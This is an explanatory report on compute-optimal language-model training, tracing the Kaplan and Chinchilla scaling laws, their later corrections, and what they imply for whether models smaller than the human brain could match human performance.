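# Compute-Optimal Training and Whether Models Smaller Than the Brain Can Match Human Ability

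## The question and the quantities it compares

Compute-optimal training means choosing a neural network's size and the amount of data it learns from to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation. In July 2022, Rohin Shah summarized new experiments on the subject in issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. A reader commented that the results strongly implied that people's brains are "undertrained (on text, at least)", and that an AI with "substantially lower parameter counts than the brain" would therefore be able to match human performance "if it's trained in a compute-optimal manner".

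The commenter was probably the AI researcher Quintin Pope. In a thread on the forum LessWrong called *wacky risky anti inductive intelligence enhancement methods*, Pope made the same argument and proposed ways for people to take in more text. The newsletter comment mentions earlier speculation about doing this.

The experiments came from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues had found that the large language models of the time were too big for the amount of text they learned from (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). The comment gives no figure for "substantially lower" and doesn't define what would count as matching a person.

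### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network in which the calculation for each piece of text also draws on the pieces before it.

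*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count of a standard transformer as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, where the width is how many numbers the network carries forward for each piece of text. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which makes about 1.5 billion parameters. The rule leaves out the table that first converts text into numbers, which adds about 5% to GPT-2's count. Hoffmann and colleagues include this table in their counts, but Kaplan and colleagues do not. The difference matters for small models but hardly affects a comparison with the brain.

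The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word. In the data Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. The vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens.

Given some text, a language model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Most of training consists of repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens.

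Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens:

- A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69.
- A probability of one tenth gives 2.30.
- Spreading the probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens gives 10.8, about where an untrained model starts.

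A lower loss is better, but loss cannot reach zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. In a fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5% if data is plentiful.

### Training compute

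A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. (Computer makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, the number of operations per second. Here speed is always "FLOP per second".) The total follows, to a good approximation, from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

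$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Kaplan and colleagues derive it, and so does *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3:

- In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP.
- In the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, there are two calculations of about the same size. One finds how the loss depends on the parameter itself. The other finds how the loss depends on the numbers passing between layers, so that the correction can reach the earlier layers too. That makes 4 more.

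The formula $6ND$ leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text being processed. In a network of GPT-2's width processing 1,024 tokens, this is about 5% of the forward pass, according to the equations of Kaplan and colleagues. It would equal the rest of the computation at around 19,000 tokens, so the approximation is most accurate for short passages and wide networks. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the formula with a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$, which is close enough for any comparison with a brain.

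Take a small case: a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, or roughly 15 billion words. Each token costs 6 billion FLOP, 2 billion forward and 4 billion backward. Twenty billion tokens then cost

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP.}$$

A machine that sustains $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would need about 33 hours. The same arithmetic for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, gives $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much.

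Training compute depends only on the product of $N$ and $D$, so the budget of the small case could also train a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 500 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. The compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest loss, and only experiments can find it. According to one of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, it is the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The 2-billion-parameter model, with 5 tokens per parameter, is undertrained, meaning that it has too little training text for its size. The 500-million-parameter model, with 80 tokens per parameter, is overtrained.

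"Overtrained" and "undertrained" are easy to confuse. Shah's summary at first mistakenly called the large models of the time "overtrained", and the correction came in the same comment that made the claim about the brain. "Overtrained" is not a criticism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models far past the ratio because small models are cheap to run, and that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 500-million-parameter model needs a quarter as much compute per token as the 2-billion-parameter one. Compute-optimality does not account for this saving or for the cost of collecting more data.

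Many models are now trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training favors the ones that score well. The way to count compute hardly changes. For one common method, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and 6 to learn from it, plus 2 more if a second copy of the model evaluates the same text for reference.

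### Synapses as the brain's parameters

A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion ($10^{14}$) synapses, though estimates vary. In this report, a "brain-sized model" is a network with $10^{14}$ parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3 has.

People compare synapses with parameters because the two do similar jobs. The strength of a synapse determines how much a signal from one nerve cell excites or inhibits the next. A parameter scales the number passed from one unit of a network to the next, and can raise or lower the result. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning and memory to those changes, just as training changes parameters. Nerve cells would be a worse match for parameters because they resemble the network's units, each of which adds up many weighted signals.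 Counting units would leave out nearly everything that training adjusts.

Synapses and parameters are only loosely comparable, so counting them gives no more than a sense of scale. A synapse's behavior can depend on its recent activity, while a parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training. Nerve cells also have adjustable properties apart from their synapses. One synapse might therefore be worth several parameters, or less than one if much of the brain's wiring is redundant.

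### Total and active parameters

Model size is also ambiguous, because some models have two parameter counts. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The table that converts text into numbers is a small exception, since each token uses only its own row. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameter count includes everything it stores, while its active count includes only the parameters it uses on any one token.

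Training compute depends on the active count, so that is the $N$ to put into $6ND$. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, does this for a number of openly available models. Two of them make the point well:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
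| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |

Trinity Large stores 50 times as many parameters as the dense Qwen3-8B but took less compute to train. Using its total parameter count in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 31. The ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on which parameters are counted. Trinity Large has about 1,300 tokens per active parameter and 43 per stored parameter.

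The brain's $10^{14}$ synapses are 250 times Trinity Large's total parameter count and about 7,700 times its active count. The total count is the fairer comparison, because $10^{14}$ includes every synapse, active or not. The active count better indicates how much computation a model does for each token. Anyone who claims that a model is "much smaller than the brain" should specify which count they are using, though for models of this size the claim is true by either count.

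### Three meanings of "match"

The most exact version of the question is whether a network smaller than the brain can reach the same loss on text as a person. It is also the version closest to the scaling laws, which predict loss. The comparison is a strange one, because people seldom have any reason to guess the exact next token. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports a direct comparison and includes a website where anyone can try the task. The researchers thought that with a few more hours of practice, people might consistently beat the smaller models of around 2017, but not modern ones. A model with lower loss than a person is better at predicting text, but this comparison doesn't measure much of what people can do.

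"Match" can also mean doing equally well on given tasks, such as answering exam questions, writing a program or diagnosing a patient. This is the most natural reading of "human performance" in the 2022 comment. Applying it requires choosing both the tasks and the people, since a typical adult and a specialist set very different standards. Loss is an imperfect guide to task performance. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to test their result. In every part of a broad collection of writing, it predicted text better than Gopher, an older DeepMind model four times its size. It also did better on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. But on the college mathematics questions it got 32% right against Gopher's 37%. Those scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the gap may be partly luck, but lower loss did not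 improve every score. Chinchilla's scores also varied widely by subject, reaching 91% on high-school government and politics.

The most demanding sense of matching human ability is learning new things as well as a person does. A person can usually learn an unfamiliar card game in an evening, after a few explanations and some practice hands. This depends on data efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of training data, and a test of existing skills may not measure it. Size could matter more for this sense than for the other two, because Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens than smaller ones need. A small network trained on much more text might therefore equal a person on every task in a chosen set but still need far more examples than the person to learn a new one. In that case, the 2022 claim could be true for loss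 and for many tasks but false for learning.

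## Training experiments on dividing compute between model size and data

The July 2022 comment relied on measurements of how large a model should be, and how much text it should train on, for a given amount of training compute. OpenAI researchers published an influential estimate in 2020, which DeepMind researchers overturned two years later.

### The 2020 advice to favor size

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In their fits, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew in proportion to a power of the training compute:

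$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.27}$$

The exponents add to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. By these exponents, a lab with ten times the compute should multiply the parameters by $10^{0.73}$, or 5.4, and the tokens by only 1.9. (Hoffmann and colleagues give these factors as 5.5 and 1.8.) The best number of tokens per parameter falls by about 65% with each tenfold increase in compute. Since larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, Kaplan and colleagues advised training very large models and stopping long before they had finished improving.

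Other labs trained Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Jurassic-1 (178 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. The largest dense model of the time, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

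**Training curves.** The researchers trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had used. Both grew as the 0.50 power of compute.

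To draw **equal-compute curves**, which the paper calls IsoFLOP profiles, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one. At a fixed budget of $C$ FLOP, a model with $N$ parameters is trained on $D = C/6N$ tokens, so larger models get less text. With $10^{20}$ FLOP, for instance, a model with 300 million parameters gets 56 billion tokens and one with 3 billion parameters gets 5.6 billion.

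Plotting the final loss of these models against their size gives a U-shaped curve. The lowest point is the compute-optimal size for that budget. Smaller models have plenty of text but too few parameters to make full use of it. Larger models could make better predictions, but the compute runs out before they have trained on enough text. Probably none of the trained models has exactly the optimal size, so the researchers fitted a parabola to the points and took its minimum.

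The optimal model sizes for the nine budgets lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The slope of that line is the exponent for parameters, 0.49. The exponent for tokens was 0.51. This method is probably the easiest of the three to trust, because it compares only finished runs and needs no theory of how loss depends on size and data.

**A formula for the loss.** The researchers also fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

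$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. To find the best split, substitute $D = C/6N$ and look for the size at which a small change no longer lowers the loss. That happens when

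$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

and solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both exponents are one half. The fit gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained with $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. For that amount of compute, the training curves gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters, the equal-compute curves 63 billion and the formula 40 billion. The researchers repeated the equal-compute experiment on another collection of web text and on computer code,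 and again found roughly equal proportions.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher used about 190 times as much compute as the largest runs in the equal-compute experiments, so the prediction was a long extrapolation. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but half the width, which cuts the number of parameters to a quarter.

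| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, after 64 examples) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

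Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also did worse on four BIG-bench tasks. At least half of those eight worse results involved mathematics or logic, though this may be chance.

The two models differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, the procedure that decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. Its developers report that this change alone lowers the loss, so it probably explains part of the gap. They also slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of training text. Because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages, so the researchers put less weight on tests of text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench. Together, these differences seem too small to explain gains of 7 to 11 points by a model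 a quarter of the size.

Chinchilla still scored far below the best humans on MMLU. The Chinchilla paper lists scores of 34.5% for the average human rater and an estimated 89.8% for experts.

Large models can still be the best choice, because the best size grows with the compute budget. According to the same projections, a lab with 17 times Gopher's compute should train a model of Gopher's size, 280 billion parameters, on 5.9 trillion tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 220 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens.

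### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. After a brief initial increase, developers usually lower it gradually until the run ends. Halfway through a long schedule it is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended there. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for nearly all their models, so their losses for shorter training were too high. Hoffmann and colleagues think this contributed to the advice to favor model size. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

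Later experiments support the point about small models but not the one about the schedule. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the difference to the table that converts text into numbers, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of both their parameter counts and their compute. This table can hold half the parameters in a model with about 20 million. Its share shrinks as models grow, so a count without it rises faster than the full count, which makes the exponent for model size too high.

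To check this, Pearce and Song used the formula from the DeepMind study to simulate training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, leaving the table out of the parameter counts. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used. They then trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the table.

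Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting with a set-up close to the 2020 one and then correcting it step by step. On one collection of web text, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
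|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Decay removed, batch size and other optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had themselves measured 0.88 before they adjusted for batch size.

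The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The original warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for some small models was longer than the entire best training run. The batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments, was also too large for small models, leaving them only a few hundred adjustments in a compute-optimal run.

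Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 with no decay. Decay lowered the loss but hardly changed which model size was best. The DeepMind researchers were therefore right about how to divide compute, but mostly wrong about why the earlier study had missed it. Two other groups found almost the same exponent with their own models and data, which is good evidence for increasing model size and data in equal proportion, although neither group trained a model with more than a billion parameters.

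### The corrected formula

The DeepMind study contained a disagreement of its own. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, looked into this at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They reconstructed the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and training compute, and its color gave the loss, to within about 0.01. This recovered 245 runs. They set aside five with extremely little text for their size and fitted the same formula again, which changed its five constants as follows:

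| Constant | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit | Standard error of Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ (loss of an ideal predictor) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ (scale of the size term) | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| $\alpha$ (exponent of the size term) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $B$ (scale of the data term) | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| $\beta$ (exponent of the data term) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

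The original fit was wrong because the DeepMind researchers averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop before it reached the best answer. They have confirmed this. The early stop also explains why their range for the exponent of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The printed paper also rounds $\beta$ to 0.28, a smaller mistake that makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

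With the corrected constants, the exponent for model size is 0.51 and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods agree. For Gopher's budget, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, while its limited training text adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08. Chinchilla's total loss is only slightly lower, at 1.97 compared with 2.00, yet it scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. A small difference in loss can evidently accompany a noticeable difference in ability, though the newer optimizer also helped Chinchilla.

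For a fixed compute budget, missing the best model size by a factor of three raises the loss only slightly, which makes the exact optimum hard to locate. With $10^{20}$ FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 2.60 for 300 million parameters, 2.55 for 1 billion and 2.63 for 3 billion.

### Why 20 tokens per parameter is not a constant

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the details of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared ways of selecting web text by training over 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. It found that the best ratio was typically 10 to 12, with no significant trend as compute increased.

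In the 2025 experiments, the ratio was about the same however the researchers selected the text, so filtering doesn't seem to explain why it was lower than DeepMind's. Other differences from the DeepMind set-up, such as model design or optimizer settings, could be responsible. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek did find a lower ratio for higher-quality data, as Besiroglu and colleagues mention, and a model could need less text if the text is better. In any case, the effect on model size is modest. For a fixed compute budget, going from 20 tokens per parameter to 11 makes the best model about a third larger.

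The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has a clearer effect. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models of a type that let them set the average token length anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes. (A byte holds one letter of English text.) With a budget of $10^{20}$ FLOP, the best ratio stayed close to 60 bytes of text per parameter at every token length. That is 60 tokens per parameter with single-byte tokens, 13 with a common tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes, and only 5 with 12-byte tokens. These figures leave out some parameters, so they are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 20. They do suggest that the amount of text matters more than the number of tokens it is cut into, which makes bytes or words a better unit than tokens for comparing a model with a person.

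Batch size also affects the result. When Porian and colleagues tuned it along with the other optimizer settings, the range of best ratios across their compute budgets narrowed from 10–39 tokens per parameter to 14–16. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that Hoffmann and colleagues did not study how their choice of batch size affected their result. Schaipp splits the data term of the formula into one part for batch size and one for the number of training steps. In this version, the best batch size grows as roughly the 0.57 power of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. For a run of 1 billion tokens, it is about 83,000 tokens, far below the 524,288 that Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their runs.

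Schaipp's formula predicts losses well, but on one of the two sets of training runs the fitted $E$ was about zero. Taken literally, this would mean a good enough model could predict text perfectly. Schaipp points out the problem and suspects that the formula does not fully capture the effect of model size. A scaling law can evidently predict well even when its constants are wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting $E$.

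Mixture-of-experts models need their own ratio, because the estimates of 20 and of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter both come from dense models. The figure of 20 could be badly wrong for mixture-of-experts models, whether one counts total or active parameters. An early study of how these models scale kept the number of training tokens fixed, as Kaplan and colleagues had. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that it may therefore have underestimated the benefit of adding experts.

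### How far the fits can be extrapolated

Scaling laws are most useful for predicting how models that nobody has trained yet will perform, but many published laws are poorly suited to this. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) examined 24 published sets of training runs used to fit laws for both model size and data. Thirteen covered too narrow a range of tokens per parameter to pass the paper's test, and three of these used only a single ratio.

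Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Each time the model doubles in size, the text doubles too, and the size and data terms of the formula shrink by nearly the same factor because their exponents are nearly equal. It is therefore hard to tell from these runs how much of the improvement came from more parameters and how much from more text. Many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ fit the results almost equally well. They give similar predictions at 20 tokens per parameter but different ones at 2 or 200, and finding the optimum requires comparing different ratios.

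Kricheli and colleagues tested this with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. One group of runs used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. Another group varied model size and the amount of text independently. Laws fitted to the second group made better predictions for models left out of the fit in 97% of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, one pair of fits gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.68 for the best model size, a wider gap than that between the 2020 and 2022 studies.

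It is less clear how much this matters for larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues made similar comparisons using 984 fully trained runs published by other groups, the more varied selections did better only 47% of the time. Most of the 13 designs that failed also missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. The researchers take this to mean that the division between size and data is uncertain, not that the laws are useless.

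The DeepMind experiments easily pass the test, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. They are less useful for questions about the brain because their models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters. The Chinchilla test extended the evidence to 70 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model would need $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens and $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2 million times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

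Extrapolating this far magnifies the effect of small errors in the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more. Two standard errors either side of their exponent for model size give a range of about 0.48 to 0.55. If we start from 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's size, the low end gives about 37 tokens per parameter for a brain-sized model, and the high end about 5. The compute-optimal amount of text would then be between about 0.5 and 3.7 quadrillion tokens.

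This range assumes that the trend stays a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a bend, with the best model size growing more slowly at larger compute budgets. If the bend continues, a brain-sized model would need still more text to be compute-optimal.

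## How far a model can shrink without losing performance

The compute-optimal model takes the least compute to train to a given loss, but a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. How much smaller the model can be matters for the 2022 claim about the brain, since a brain-sized model has about 1,400 times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

### The smallest size for a given loss

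In the fitted formula, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, training on more text increases $D$, which shrinks only the last term. A model with $N$ parameters therefore cannot get below a loss of $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, however much text it trains on, so reaching any given loss above $E$ requires a minimum model size.

Let $N_0$ and $D_0$ be the compute-optimal size and amount of text for some loss. At that point $\alpha A/N_0^{\alpha} = \beta B/D_0^{\beta}$, so the data term is $\alpha/\beta$ times the size term. Together they put the loss above $E$ by

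$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}}.$$

With unlimited text the data term vanishes. The smallest model that can reach the same loss then has a size term equal to this whole amount:

$$\frac{A}{N_{\min}^{\alpha}} = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{N_{\min}}{N_0} = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

In a compute-optimal model, roughly half of the avoidable loss comes from the model's limited size and half from its limited text. Without the loss from limited text, the loss from limited size could nearly double without raising the total. Because that loss changes so slowly with model size $N$, the model could shrink to about one seventh of its size before the loss nearly doubled. The exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data, give this fraction as $1.951^{-2.875}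 = 0.146$.

For Gopher's training budget, the optimal model has 72 billion parameters and a loss 0.157 above $E$. A model with 10 billion parameters could not match that loss, because it would still be 0.160 above $E$ after unlimited training. The smallest model that could match it has about 10.5 billion parameters.

### The price of a smaller model

Getting close to the minimum is expensive. Suppose a model has a fraction $k$ of the optimal parameters. Setting its loss equal to the compute-optimal loss and solving for $d$, the factor by which the text must grow, gives

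$$d = \left[1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(k^{-\alpha} - 1\right)\right]^{-1/\beta}.$$

For a model one third the optimal size, $k^{-\alpha}$ is $3^{0.3478} = 1.465$. The bracket comes to 0.511, and $d$ is 6.3. Training compute rises by a factor of 6.3/3, or 2.1. Other sizes work out as follows:

| Size relative to the optimum | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
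| 1/3 | 6.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 1/4 | 18 times | 4.5 times |
| 1/5 | 70 times | 14 times |
| 1/6 | 710 times | 120 times |
| 1/7 | impossible | impossible |

The budget does not appear in the equation, so these factors are the same for small and large models. In a 2023 post, *Go smol or go home*, Harm de Vries made the same calculation with DeepMind's original constants and proposed a "critical model size" of about 30% of the optimum, which takes twice the compute. De Vries meant this as a region of diminishing returns, not a hard limit. With the corrected constants, a model of that size takes 2.6 times the compute.

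The blog Educating Silicon recalculated the trade-off with the corrected exponents rounded to two digits, and its figures agree closely with the table down to about a fifth of the optimal size. Rounding matters much more nearer the limit. At 15% of the optimal size, the blog's figure is almost 600,000 times the compute, while the unrounded exponents give about 10,000 times, and both amounts are infeasible.

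The extra text must also be mostly new. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that models trained in the standard way start to overfit after too many passes over the same data, meaning they get worse at predicting other text even as they get better at predicting their training text.

### How firm the figure of one seventh is

Moving both exponents by two standard errors puts the minimum between about one ninth and one sixth of the optimal size. Other sets of training runs give a wider spread. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, then fitted the same formula to larger and larger subsets of the runs. Putting their exponents into the ratio above gives these minimum sizes:

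| Runs included in the fit | Minimum size relative to the optimum |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | about 1/400 |
| Up to 250 tokens per parameter | about 1/100 |
| All runs | about 1/22 |

The estimated minimum rises when the fit includes more heavily overtrained models. This matches Sardana and colleagues' warning that laws fitted at ordinary ratios of text to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios. Kricheli and colleagues expect this collection of runs to separate the effects of model size and data well because its ratios vary so much. However, none of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model, so the formula may be too simple for runs that long.

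The figure of one seventh could therefore be wrong by a factor of about three. The practical limit changes less, since a model one tenth the optimal size would still need about 120 times as much text under the exponents from all 47 runs.

### Where a gap of 100 or 1,000 could come from

If a brain-sized transformer were compute-optimal, with 20 training tokens per parameter, a smaller model would need at least about 15 trillion parameters to match it, however much text it trained on. That is about 200 times Chinchilla's size. A model one third the original's size would need about 13 quadrillion tokens to match it, around 350 times as many as Qwen3-8B trained on. With a fixed training recipe, extra data can make a compute-optimal model several times smaller without losing performance, but not 100 or 1,000 times smaller.

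A better network design, training method or choice of text can shrink a model more. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ describe one design trained in one way on one kind of text. If $\alpha$ stays the same, the size needed for a given size term is proportional to $A^{1/\alpha}$, so halving $A$ cuts the size by a factor of 7. Reducing $A$ to a fifth would cut it by a factor of 100, and to an eleventh by about 1,000. Ability per parameter has risen a great deal across model generations.

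A much smaller model can also match a larger one if the larger one was far from compute-optimal. Take a transformer with $10^{14}$ parameters and only 1 trillion training tokens, or 0.01 tokens per parameter. Its limited size adds 0.0065 to the loss and its limited training text adds 0.085, so nearly all its parameters are wasted. A model with 340 billion parameters, about 1/300 as many, would reach the same loss if trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. With unlimited text, 50 billion parameters would be enough, which is 1/2,000 as many.

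Gopher is a real but milder example. It was trained on about one token per parameter, and a model one fortieth its size, with about 7 billion parameters, could reach the same loss given enough text.

The hypothetical example applies the formula where it is least reliable. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were unexpectedly high. If that pattern continues, a very large, severely undertrained model would do worse than the formula predicts, and an even smaller model could match it.

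The 2022 claim therefore depends heavily on its premise. Scaling laws allow only a modest reduction in size if the brain is compute-optimal for its experience, but a very large one if it is badly undertrained, provided that brains follow anything like the same law.

### Do the laws hold for overtrained models?

Most of the runs behind the formula used ordinary amounts of text for the model's size. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the formula on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using three collections of web text and ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

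At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss above $E$ fell as a power of training compute. Raising the ratio above 20 increased the loss for a given amount of compute but hardly changed the exponent. The formula predicts this when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, and the result supports the idea that the loss penalty from overtraining is about the same at every scale. At 5 tokens per parameter, however, the trend became unreliable.

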